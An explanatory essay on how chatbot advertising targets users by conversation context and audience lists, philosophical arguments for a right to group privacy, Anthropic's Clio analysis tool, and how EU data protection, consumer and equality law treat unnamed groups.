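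The data used to choose ads depends on the user's country and settings. With ad personalisation on, OpenAI can use past chats, saved memories and the user's earlier reactions to ads. With it off, OpenAI uses the current conversation and basic facts such as general location and language. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Pogorelec's article probably describes the rules for those countries, since it came out a week after the European launch date given in Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). OpenAI does not list the UK as an exception, and its help page does not make clear whether personalisation is on by default where it is offered.

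### What advertisers learn

Advertisers receive totals for views, clicks, spending and "conversions", such as purchases. OpenAI does not give them users' chats, memories, names, email addresses or precise locations.

Clicking an ad can still reveal information about a user. Advertisers may add a tag to an ad's link, and the tag stays attached when someone clicks. Suppose a lender assigns a unique tag to a campaign with the hint "people looking for ways to cover a bill before payday". When a user clicks and fills in a loan application, the lender gets her name from the form and the campaign from the tag, so it can guess what she had been discussing. The guess may be wrong, because OpenAI treats hints as guidance rather than strict rules, but the lender has connected her name to a segment without OpenAI disclosing either.

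### 404 Media's test

*How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026) describes two ads that the technology news site 404 Media bought to see how the system worked. Both ads warned that ChatGPT wasn't private and linked to a story about contractors who read users' chats. In the context hint, 404 Media asked for people interested in privacy, or "people who are asking about current technology and AI topics".

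Cox also found that advertisers can upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, codes that identify phones to advertisers. OpenAI then looks for matching ChatGPT accounts. Cox did not try this on anyone, and wrote in a newsletter about the test that the ads used no personal data.

Advertisers can first scramble the addresses and numbers by hashing them, which always turns the same address into the same code. Hashing makes the file less revealing to someone who intercepts it, but OpenAI can still find matches by hashing its own users' addresses and comparing the codes.

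OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* describes three uses for such a list. An advertiser can show an ad only to people on it, hide the ad from them, or multiply its bid for them by between 0.1 and 10. The first and third uses require at least 25,000 matched users. Cox put the minimum at 25,000 entries, but entries that match no account don't count, so the list usually has to be longer.

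OpenAI told Cox that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes a part of the reply in which the company added that advertisers cannot see who matched. OpenAI deletes the uploaded files, usually within 24 hours.

### What a minimum audience size prevents

Hiding the matches keeps an advertiser from learning which people on its list use ChatGPT. The minimum size makes it hard to aim an ad at one person, and it is strict by industry standards. X, the social network, accepts lists with 100 matched users, or 500 through its standard advertising interface.

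Advertisers may be able to get around OpenAI's minimum audience size. OpenAI checks that at least 25,000 people remain after any exclusions, but its instructions don't mention a second check after the advertiser also narrows the campaign by location or topic. A list of 25,000 people across a country might include only three in a particular town. OpenAI may have another safeguard against this, since it promised at launch to prevent narrow targeting.

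Exclusion lists have no minimum size. PPC Land, an advertising news site, reported that the minimum at first applied to every use of a list and that OpenAI later lifted it for exclusions. This makes sense if the concern is singling people out, because hiding an ad from 5,000 people doesn't aim it at anyone. But advertisers could still use exclusions to treat a group differently. For example, a bank could upload the email addresses of its 5,000 oldest customers and hide the ad for its better savings account from them. The discrimination rule in OpenAI's ad policies covers the content of ads, although OpenAI's terms for its audience tools require advertisers to use their lists lawfully.

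Neither protection stops an advertiser from targeting people based on what their conversations reveal. A lender that relies on context hints uploads no list, so the minimum doesn't apply. Even if it did, a large segment would suit the lender.

### A debt question and a high-cost loan

Suppose the insurance customer from the first section lives in the United States and pastes her letter, without her name, into ChatGPT. She asks how to find $500 for the premium and the heating bill. She should see no ads, because her letter mentions a second stroke. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated in November 2026, exclude ads from conversations that disclose a sensitive health condition or a personal vulnerability such as grief, housing instability or serious financial hardship.

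She might instead leave out the stroke for privacy and ask, "My income arrives on the 28th. How can I cover a $500 bill until then?" That looks like an ordinary question about money. In April 2026, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about financial, medical and legal advice, and under its policy a passing reference to a sensitive subject doesn't necessarily rule out ads. Her reworded question could therefore be eligible for ads, and it no longer contains the stroke, which was the clearest signal that OpenAI shouldn't show her any.

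The policy lets US lenders advertise personal loans if OpenAI approves them, case by case. It bans ads for debt settlement, credit repair and debt assistance, but it sets no maximum interest rate. An annual rate of 99%, which some states allow, would not by itself break a stated rule. A borrower who repaid $500 in 12 equal monthly instalments would pay about $307 in interest at 99% and about $50 at 18%. OpenAI could still reject the lender, and a reviewer might decide that the loan falls under the ban on ads that exploit users to obtain money.

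Excluding obvious hardship lowers t in the average gap, D × (t − f), because the people in the worst trouble don't see the ad. D stays the same for anyone whose trouble is only implied. OpenAI's software also has to infer hardship before it can withhold the ad, which is the same inference the exclusion is meant to guard against.

OpenAI has not explained these rules consistently. It still tells users on its help page that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics "including personal health, mental health, or politics". Search Engine Journal pointed out in August that the April change had superseded the launch announcement, which had ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" such as health.

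### What reached trackers on nine chatbots

OpenAI's promise about advertisers doesn't cover every way a chatbot company might pass on information. Many websites and apps contain trackers, pieces of code from other companies that report on what visitors do. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (2026), Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, most of them at the IMDEA Networks research institute in Madrid, tested the websites of nine chatbot services and the eight available Android apps. They compared the results under different cookie choices, subscriptions and privacy settings.

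Every service contained at least one outside advertising or tracking tool, and the researchers counted 44 outside organisations. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight apps sent these organisations material from conversations, including web addresses, titles, prompts and screenshots. The same transmission often contained a lasting identifier for the user. Some services also left conversations open to anyone who had the web address, so a tracker that received the address could read the whole conversation.

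These totals cover all nine services and are not evidence about ChatGPT in particular. OpenAI tells users that it shares their cookie codes, IP addresses and hashed contact details, but not their conversations, with partners to market its own products.

Even a conversation's title can be enough to target someone. A chatbot might title a conversation "Catching up on missed rent", and a tracker that received the title with a lasting identifier could recognise the same browser later. An outside company would then know what the person had discussed and could single them out, which would defeat both protections in OpenAI's ad system. Oliveira and colleagues did not show that the recipients used the material this way. They reported their findings to the companies and to European data protection authorities.

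### Meta AI chats and ads elsewhere

Meta uses what people say to its assistant, Meta AI, to help choose the posts and ads they see on services such as Facebook and Instagram. It announced in October 2025 that this would begin on 16 December. Meta's example was someone who chats about hiking and later sees ads for hiking boots. The company said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads, but its list did not include debt. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

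Someone who sees a loan ad below a question about bills can guess why it is there. The connection is much harder to see when the ad appears on Instagram three days later, and Meta can combine the conversation with years of other information about the same person. ChatGPT's personalised ads have a milder form of this problem, since an old chat can affect which ads appear in a new one. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) argues that whether a company trains on people's prompts now matters less than whether those prompts shape its system's understanding of them.

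### The case for contextual ads

Contextual advertising chooses ads based on what someone is reading or writing at the moment. Its defenders argue that it needs less personal data than tracking people across websites. A company doesn't need a person's name or browsing history to show a mattress ad beside their question about mattresses. OpenAI's European system, which leaves out past chats and memory, comes close to this approach.

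OpenAI defends the ads mainly as a way to expand access. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), it announced that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year and said they helped keep a free version available. It also argued that ads are useful to people who are already comparing products. In March it had reported that few users dismissed the ads and that its measures of trust had not fallen.

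The privacy argument is good for stored data, because a company cannot leak or sell a profile it never built, but it is weaker for inference. Someone reading a news article about debt could be a student or an accountant, whereas someone asking ChatGPT about debt may explain how much they owe, when they get paid and who depends on them, so one message could reveal more than months of browsing.

### Skew and harm

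It is unclear whether ChatGPT's ads reach some groups more than others. OpenAI selects ads partly by their expected outcomes, and similar predictions on Facebook skewed ad delivery by sex and race. OpenAI's announcements in February and August 2026 included no breakdown of viewers by age, sex, race or income, and no measure of whether people who bought through the ads were worse off. OpenAI bans ads for individual jobs and homes, two of the areas where skew on Facebook caused the most concern, but still allows ads for loans and credit cards.

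It can be difficult for outsiders to trace who served an ad. The Capitol Forum, an investigative news service, asked about 11 ads it had received on DeepAI, a smaller chatbot. DeepAI's founder said one of the company's advertising partners had not served them, and its other named partner denied serving them.

Researchers could try a version of the Facebook experiments on ChatGPT, if OpenAI's terms allowed it. They could take phone numbers or email addresses from public voter records and upload one list of women and one of men, each with at least 25,000 matches. Both lists would be eligible for the same two ads, one for a nursing course and one for a lorry-driving course. Suppose the women's list produced 300 views of the nursing ad and 200 of the driving ad, and the men's list produced the reverse. The odds that a view was of the nursing ad rather than the driving ad would then be 2.25 times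 as high for women as for men:

**(300 / 200) / (200 / 300) = 2.25**

Comparing two ads within each list controls for any difference in how much men and women use ChatGPT. But women may also ask more questions about nursing, and the totals would not distinguish the effect of those questions from the effect of a prediction that women are more likely to click. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need to know what people had been discussing, which OpenAI does not share with advertisers, for good reason.

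## The proposal for a right to group privacy

A lender that advertises in ChatGPT can target people who are short of money without learning who any of them are. Most privacy rights cover only information about an identifiable person, so they would not help those people. Several philosophers have therefore argued that privacy should protect groups as well as individuals. They disagree about whether the right would belong to the group or to its members, and about how far it would stop others from drawing conclusions about the group.

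### From shared secrets to groups made by software

The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein wrote about "group privacy" in the 1970s, but he meant the privacy that people need when they confide in one another. American football players in a huddle, for example, need to agree on the next play without the other team hearing. Spouses rely on similar confidences, as do lawyers and their clients. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) point out in *Group Privacy* that Bloustein wanted to protect each individual's interest in associating with others, not an interest of the group.

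In their book, a collection of essays, they ask whether the idea of group privacy can move from "their" privacy, which is just the sum of the members' privacy, to "its" privacy, which the group has but no member has alone.

The editors were mainly thinking of groups that companies and governments create by analysing data. In *Safety in Numbers?*, a chapter of the book, Taylor (2016) argues that solving the problem of individual identifiability does not solve the problem for groups. One of her examples is a project in the Dutch city of Eindhoven that used lights, colours and scents to influence how people behaved in busy nightlife areas. The project affected people because they were there at night, and it did not need to identify them.

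Nathaniel Raymond, who has worked as a human rights investigator, gives a more serious hypothetical example in another chapter. A United Nations agency publishes a map of the camps where the most displaced people have recently arrived, but leaves out a centre for former child soldiers. Another organisation writes on its blog that it is helping these children in the camp with the largest influx, without naming the camp. An armed group identifies the camp by comparing the map with the blog, then attacks it and abducts the children without needing any of their names.

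### Floridi's case for a right held by the group

Luciano Floridi, one of the book's editors, tries to show that a group can hold a right to privacy as a group. An obvious difficulty is that there are too many possible groups for anyone to list them all and check whether someone had violated their rights. A set of n people has 2ⁿ subsets, so 30 people can form more than a billion groups.

Floridi replies that nobody has to start with a list, because a group is created when someone who has a purpose chooses which features matter for it. A retailer that wants to sell products to pregnant women in Oxford creates that group by deciding to look for them. The women are already pregnant and living in Oxford, but the retailer chooses those features to define the group. Only groups that somebody has singled out in this way need protection.

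Floridi then uses a pile of books to explain how a group could have a right that its members lack.

| Property | Each book | The pile | Corresponding view of privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has an author | Yes | No | Only individuals can have it |
| Can catch fire | Yes | Yes | A group has it because its members do |
| Is too heavy for one person to lift | No | Yes | A group can have it as a group |

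Floridi's example of the last view is a private funeral. It would be odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to a private funeral, but the friends and relatives can claim one together. He compares this to a nation's right to govern itself, which no citizen holds alone.

He treats information about a person or group as part of their identity, and privacy as a right not to have that identity changed in unknown, unwanted or unintended ways. He therefore compares a violation of privacy to kidnapping, which is just as wrong in a public street, rather than to trespassing, which requires a private place.

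In practice, Floridi would accept a more modest first step, a right that groups have only because their members do. "There are very few Moby-Dicks," he writes. "Most of us are sardines." He argues that fishermen cast their net for the whole shoal, so protecting a sardine may require protecting the shoal.

The funeral is a convincing example, but it doesn't show whether the pregnant women in Oxford have a right to group privacy. The mourners know each other, agree on what they want and can turn strangers away, whereas the women may never have met and don't know that the retailer has grouped them.

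### Mittelstadt's limited right

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt addressed groups of this kind in 2017. His argument begins with software that describes each person by a limited number of features and groups those who match, such as dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly. These people never chose to form a group and probably don't know they belong to one. The group may exist only as long as a company finds it useful.

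The company then makes decisions about people based on their group. It might offer the Welsh dog owners cheaper health insurance. One member's behaviour can also affect the rest. If some members of a group fail to repay their loans, a lender may treat the others as riskier, including people it has no data on yet. Members have little power to object, because they lose control over their data once the company has irreversibly removed the identifiers.

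Mittelstadt calls these "ad hoc groups", to distinguish them from bodies that people join, such as trade unions, and from groups defined by inherited or acquired characteristics, such as ethnic groups. He accepts that an ad hoc group has no will and cannot act, but argues that others can have duties to it as long as it has interests they could harm. They can estimate those interests from what its members would want, such as accurate classification.

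He proposes a right of "inviolate personality", a phrase from an 1890 article on privacy by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. For an ad hoc group, this "personality" consists of the company's rules for deciding who belongs and its predictions about how members will behave. The right concerns how the company creates and changes these rules and predictions.

Mittelstadt considers three strengths of the right. The strongest would let its holders control the analysis, and the weakest would only encourage companies to explain it. He thinks a middle version is practical. It would let people oversee the analysis without controlling it, and would require companies to keep them informed. The group would not have a veto, since others could weigh the group's interests against individual privacy and the benefits of the analysis.

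Under this version, the insurer in the first section would have to tell customers that it had classed them as old, ill and short of money, and that it offered people in that group the plan with fees. This could help them a great deal, because the insurer's scheme depends on them not shopping around.

### Predictions about people who disclosed nothing

*Predictive Privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2022) focuses on how companies get information about people who never gave it to them. If a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation on their profiles, the company has millions of examples. It could train a model to find which "likes" go with which orientation, then apply it to users who left the field blank. The training examples do not need names, so anonymising them does not prevent the predictions.

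Mühlhoff distinguishes prediction from stealing data and from re-identifying people in an anonymised dataset. Theft and re-identification give the attacker information that somebody recorded about the victim, whereas a prediction can produce information that nobody had recorded.

He defines a violation of "predictive privacy" as predicting sensitive information about a person or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction does not have to be correct.

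A simple calculation shows why individual consent does little to prevent this. On an invented social network, 3,000 followers of a certain page have stated whether they have a particular medical condition, and 60% of them have it. The standard error of that estimate is

**√(0.6 × 0.4 / 3,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points**

If one of the 3,000 withdraws their answer, the estimate barely changes. If nine in ten withdraw, 300 answers remain and the standard error rises to about 2.8 points. The network could still be fairly confident that more than half of the page's followers have the condition, including those who never answered. This assumes that the people who keep their answers public are typical of the page's followers. If they aren't, the network's predictions will be less accurate, but it may act on them anyway.

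A user who refuses to share data gains little protection unless almost everyone else refuses too, and a user who agrees helps companies make predictions about others. Mühlhoff concludes that consent should not be enough to justify data processing that affects other people. He would also extend data protection rules to anonymised data, trained models and predictions about people. A company would need approval for a model's purpose before building the model, and could not later sell it or use it for something else. He thinks there should be a political debate about which uses of anonymised data benefit society, rather than a ban on all of them.

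### Secrets and inferences

In 2020, the philosophers Michele Loi and Markus Christen argued that "group privacy" covers two different things. The first is the privacy of a secret that members share, as in the saying "what happens in Vegas stays in Vegas". The guests at a bachelor party, for example, all know what happened there and don't want their partners to find out. The second is "inferential privacy", which limits the conclusions that outsiders can draw about people from a feature they have in common, such as smoking.

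Loi and Christen agree with Floridi that some groups can hold a right to the first kind. They don't think this supports a group right to the second kind, because smokers share no secret as a group and may not think of themselves as one. This is a strong objection to using the funeral as a model for market segments.

They also argue that an absolute right against inferences, whoever held it, would be implausible. It would have allowed smokers to block the research that linked smoking to cancer. They might have wanted to do so to avoid higher insurance premiums, but the discovery also helped people who had not yet started smoking. People also often draw inferences without meaning to. Someone may realise from small signs that a friend has lost their job, and it makes little sense to forbid a thought they can't help having.

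Most supporters of group privacy can accept this, because they don't ask for an absolute right. The right Mittelstadt proposes would have to be balanced against the benefits of research. Mühlhoff's definition covers predictions that could lead to unequal treatment, so it can distinguish the discovery that smoking causes cancer from an insurer's use of that discovery to set a customer's premium. Differential privacy doesn't prevent either the discovery or the insurer's use of it.

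Floridi's account is harder to defend against the objection. He allows exceptions in special circumstances, but he starts from the view that unwanted changes to a group's identity violate its rights. Epidemiologists regularly change what others believe about groups, so under such a right they might have to justify much of their ordinary work.

Loi and Christen allow for a limited right to as much protection from inferences as is possible without placing unreasonable burdens on others. But they think this right would belong to individuals, even when many people have it for the same reason.

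### Medical research

Medicine depends on conclusions about groups. Doctors can't find out whether a drug is dangerous in pregnancy without comparing pregnant women who took it with others who didn't. If the women in the study had a collective right to suppress the result, they could withhold a warning from women who become pregnant later.

Mittelstadt suggests that researchers could consult groups of patients as well as asking individuals for consent. This might work for people with a known disease, especially if they already have a patients' association. It would not work for people whom an algorithm has just identified as at risk, because the researchers would have to reveal the risk to consult them.

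Mühlhoff's approval system could allow the drug study and prevent an insurer from using the resulting model to set premiums. It would also cause delays and prevent some discoveries, since researchers often find uses for data that nobody expected when they collected it.

### Who would exercise the right?

An ad hoc group cannot hold a meeting, give consent or hire a lawyer. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their conclusion. One person could belong to more than a thousand groups at once, and the membership of each could change in a moment. The members may also want different things. If a news website classes people as male conservative sports fans, one of them may like the articles the site selects, another may object to any selection, and a third may not be conservative.

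Supporters could answer that young children have rights even though adults must exercise them, and that a charity or regulator could do this for an ad hoc group. Taylor and colleagues suggest letting data protection authorities investigate before a company processes data, without waiting for a complaint. Mittelstadt points to class actions, in which someone can sue on behalf of every owner of a faulty car, even though the owners weren't a group before the lawsuit. However, car owners can usually find out whether they own that model, whereas people in a market segment may have no way to check whether they belong to it.

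It can also be unclear which group holds the right. In the first section's example, the insurer's model labels 160 of the 200 customers who are old, ill and short of money, and 80 others by mistake. The group could be the 200 people whom the label describes or the 240 who receive it. Floridi's account points to the 240, because the insurer created that group by labelling them. They are also the ones who pay the $100 in fees. But an organisation for elderly customers would not naturally represent a healthy forty-year-old labelled by mistake.

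The insurer could instead have a duty to record whom it labels, tell them and justify the fees. That would help all 240 people, and nobody would have to decide whether they can hold rights as a group. Mittelstadt himself writes that if ad hoc groups cannot hold rights, the protections could rest on individual rights or on duties for the organisations that process the data. Such duties seem a better basis for protecting market segments, since they keep most of the practical benefit of his proposal without relying on its most doubtful claim, that such groups can hold rights.

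It also avoids the danger, identified by Taylor and colleagues, that a group's privacy can work against its own members. Feminist scholars have long pointed out that family privacy can hide domestic abuse. An authority might also claim to have respected people's rights because it had assessed the risks to the population as a whole, even though it had ignored what happened to individuals.

### Privacy or fairness

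Some of these cases may not be about privacy. The policyholder's main complaint would presumably be that the insurer charged her $100 because she was old, ill and short of money, not that it had formed a belief about her.

Two changes to the example separate the complaints. Suppose first that the insurer still infers who is old and ill but gives everyone the free extension. On Mittelstadt's account, the insurer may still have violated the group's right by creating an identity for it without its members' knowledge. Mühlhoff would object only if the inference could still lead to unequal treatment. Now suppose the policyholder states her age, illness and income in her letter, and the insurer charges her the $100 because of them. A right against inferences would not help her because the insurer inferred nothing, but she is just as badly off as in the original example.

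For prices and offers, then, unfair treatment describes the wrong better than loss of privacy does. Mühlhoff comes close to saying this, because he wants predictive privacy to protect equality and fairness, among other values.

Exposure is different because it can give a person a complaint about privacy even if the targeting saves her money. Mühlhoff mentions a US supermarket chain that used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. If the chain sent one of these customers vouchers for baby products, her family could see them and learn she was pregnant before she was ready to tell anyone.

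Supporters of group privacy also reply that people usually can't challenge unfair treatment until it has happened and someone has noticed it, whereas limits on prediction can apply earlier. Mittelstadt adds that anti-discrimination laws protect people on the basis of characteristics such as race and sex, while software can create groups that share no such characteristic and that no law was written to protect, such as Welsh dog owners who exercise regularly.

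### Clio and the privacy of large groups

Anthropic has considered group privacy in one of its systems. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe a tool that shows how people use Claude without requiring staff to read their conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and a final check removes any that still contain private information. The team audited the results for 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

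Their definition of private information includes not just names but anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Large groups don't get the same protection. For example, the team compared languages and reported that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss care for the elderly.

That finding is harmless, but the same method could produce a more sensitive one. Suppose gambling debts came up in 6% of conversations in one language but 2% of conversations overall. A lender that saw these figures might become wary of everyone who speaks that language, including people who have never gambled or used Claude. A charity could use the same figures to decide where to offer debt advice.

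Tamkin and colleagues list "group privacy violations" as a remaining risk, in which aggregated data could reveal sensitive information about a community without revealing anything specific to an individual. They consider this unlikely, based on their privacy evaluations, and say they will keep auditing the system and use newer versions of Claude in it.

Those measures are better suited to catching details about individuals. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later criticised Clio's safeguards as inadequate even for that purpose, based on laboratory tests. The paper explains that the model that does the final check gives its best score to descriptions containing only general details. The sentence "speakers of this language often ask about gambling debts" contains only general details, so it could get the best score.

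Other features of Clio would do more to protect groups. Anthropic limits who can use the system, and therefore who can use it to draw conclusions about a community. Clio also does not support analysis by geography, which restricts the communities those users can study.

A group veto would be very hard to apply to Clio, because Anthropic would have to find someone entitled to speak for everyone who uses a language. The oversight Mittelstadt proposes would be more manageable, because Anthropic could publish its conclusions about each language, as it did with care for the elderly, and let speakers dispute them. But publishing the gambling figures would also give them to the lender. Mühlhoff's limits on purpose would address that problem more directly, by letting the charity use the figures for debt advice and forbidding the lender to use them to decide who gets a loan.

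## European and American law on unidentified groups

Existing law restricts some of what a company may do to people it cannot name, whereas Mühlhoff's purpose limits and Mittelstadt's right of oversight are only proposals. Data protection and privacy laws apply when a company handles information about an identifiable person, while equality and consumer laws cover how it treats people, whether or not it knows who they are.

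European and American law can both be tested on a hypothetical online shop that normally sells a heater for $50. The shop sends a language model only the label "over 65, low income" and asks what to charge, and the model suggests $58 because such customers rarely compare prices. The shop's own software then guesses which visitors fit the label from the pages they view, the age of their device and a code stored in their browser, and shows those visitors the higher price.

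Suppose 1,000 of the shop's 10,000 visitors are over 65 and on low incomes, and the software labels 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. The average gap, D × (t − f), is $8 × (0.6 − 0.1) = $4. The software labels 600 people correctly and 900 wrongly, so most people who see the higher price aren't in the group the shop was targeting.

### When the GDPR applies

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers personal data, which it defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". The label that the shop sends to the model describes millions of people without identifying any of them, so the GDPR probably does not cover that exchange.

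The legal position changes when the shop attaches the label to a visitor, whose record might then read "browser 7F3C: over 65, low income". Only one visitor has that browser code, even though many people share the label. Recital 26 of the GDPR lists "singling out" as a means of identification, and Recital 30 gives IP addresses and cookie codes as examples of online identifiers that can help a company profile and identify people. In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board takes the same view of advertising firms that follow nameless visitors.

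Other ways of sorting visitors are harder to classify. The shop could show the higher price to everyone who arrives from a pensioners' coupon site, without storing anything about them. Its server would still receive each visitor's IP address. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data if the website has a legal way to find out whose it is. A physical shop that raised its prices on the morning when pensioners travel free would need no personal data.

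If the GDPR applies, the shop needs a legal basis for the profiling, such as consent. It also has to tell visitors about the profiling, and they can generally object to it. The GDPR's protection against fully automated decisions covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and charging an extra $8 for a heater probably doesn't have such an effect. A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, also requires the shop to get consent to store or read the browser code for this purpose, even if the code is not personal data.

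None of these rules sets the price. A regulator could argue that the scheme breaches the GDPR's general fairness requirement, but a shop with valid consent and a clear notice might well be able to keep charging $58.

### EDPS v SRB

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice considered a company that held data without names while another organisation held the key linking the data to people. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had written off the shares of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, and arranged its sale in 2017. It later invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they were owed compensation, and 2,855 of them submitted 23,822 comments.

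The Single Resolution Board (SRB) gave the consultancy Deloitte 1,104 comments, each labelled with a random code instead of a name. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

The Court rejected the EDPS's argument that pseudonymised data is personal data for everyone as long as someone has the key. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, but they might not be for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking.

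The EDPS nevertheless won the appeal. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), explains that the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them. The Court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, but courts interpret the definition of personal data in those rules the same way as the GDPR's.

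On this reasoning, the insurance customer's letter is still personal data for the insurer after software removes her name, because the insurer knows who sent it. It may not be personal data for an outside company that runs the model, depending on whether that company could realistically identify her given the cost, time and available technology. As re-identification tools such as Lermen and colleagues' AI agent become cheaper, the same letter could become personal data for more of the companies that receive it. However, the Court treats a method of identification as unlikely to be used if the law forbids it or it would take disproportionate effort.

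The shop's request to the model is simpler because it contains no letter and no code. If the shop added the visitor's browser code, each request would concern a particular visitor, at least for the shop.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed adding three sentences to the GDPR's definition as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus:

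- Information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person.
- It would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use.
- It would not become personal data for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

The lawyer Ulrich Baumgartner argues in IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus* that the first two sentences only restate the Court's case law. He accepts that the third would overturn part of it, because the Court has held that data can become personal for the sender too when the recipient can identify people. The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the whole change in February 2026. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they think it goes beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

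The change might have helped the shop. If it knew visitors only by their browser codes and had no way to learn their names, it could have argued that it couldn't identify them, even while charging them more. The success of that argument would have depended on whether "identify" still included singling someone out, which is unclear from the three sentences.

The member states opposed the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October. The position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. For its *Ranking* of members of the Parliament, the campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 of their proposed amendments on the GDPR and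 electronic privacy. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its talks because of a split in the EPP, its largest political group. The GDPR's original definition therefore still applies.

### Facts that data reveals indirectly

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

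In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* that this covers facts that data reveals only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, the authorities published the declarations online, including information about each person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, the court held that publishing such data counted as processing sensitive data.

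The ruling doesn't cover the label "over 65, low income", because neither age nor income is a special category. In 2024 the Court ruled that the details customers enter when ordering pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. If the shop also sold these medicines and grouped visitors by their orders, it would therefore need explicit consent or another exception.

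It is unclear how far the 2022 ruling extends. If it covered every text from which a language model could infer something sensitive, it might cover most personal letters. A company may also not know what its model has inferred. In *Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a report for a Council of Europe committee, Barberá and Popa-Fabre (2025) warn that models can generate information about someone's health or politics without the responsible organisation knowing.

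A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have reversed the ruling. PYMNTS reported that the draft would have limited the extra protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person. The Commission left this limit out of the proposal it published.

### European rules on advertising and exploitation

The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses special categories of data, or ads based on profiling children. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so these bans apply only when the platform uses personal data. Our shop is not a platform if it sells only its own goods, and the price of a heater on its own website is not a paid ad. If the shop advertised the heater on a large social network, the network could lawfully aim the ad at people who are over 65 and poor, but not at people it had profiled as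 having heart failure.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", whether or not they use personal data. The ban applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

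The shop's label includes two of the three protected vulnerabilities, but the ban probably would not cover the shop. An extra $8 is unlikely to count as significant harm, though harm can accumulate under the Act. The shop could also argue that it took advantage of its customers' habits without changing their behaviour. The ban would be more likely to cover a high-cost loan. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban give the example of ads for predatory financial products aimed at people in low-income areas who are in desperate financial trouble.

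Two consumer laws could apply even when the harm is much smaller. Since 2022, online sellers in the EU have had to tell customers if they personalised a price through automated decision-making. The directive's introduction mentions prices for "specific categories of consumer", so a price for a segment should count. The law on unfair commercial practices also protects groups that are especially vulnerable because of their age, infirmity or credulity. If a seller could foresee that a practice would distort only such a group's decisions, courts judge it by its effect on an average member of that group. The shop would have to tell customers that it had personalised the price, and couldn't mislead older customers by saying that everyone paid $58.

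### European equality law

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without a good enough reason. Neither requires a named victim. In 2008, the Court of Justice considered a case in which a director of a Belgian company that fitted garage doors had said publicly that the company would not hire "immigrants" because customers didn't want them in their homes. The Court held that this was direct discrimination even though no particular applicant had complained.

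The protection depends heavily on the characteristic. EU-wide bans on discrimination cover the following:

| Characteristic | At work | In shops and services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race or ethnic origin | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | No |
| Disability | Yes | No |
| Religion or belief | Yes | No |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | No |
| Income | No | No |

The shop could not charge women or Roma customers more, but no EU equality directive stops it from charging old or poor people more. A 2008 proposal to extend the protection to age, disability, religion and sexual orientation in shops and services stalled because it needed the agreement of every member state. The ban on sex discrimination in services also excludes the content of advertising, so a bank would not break it by advertising "Savings made beautiful" to women, but would break it by offering them a lower interest rate.

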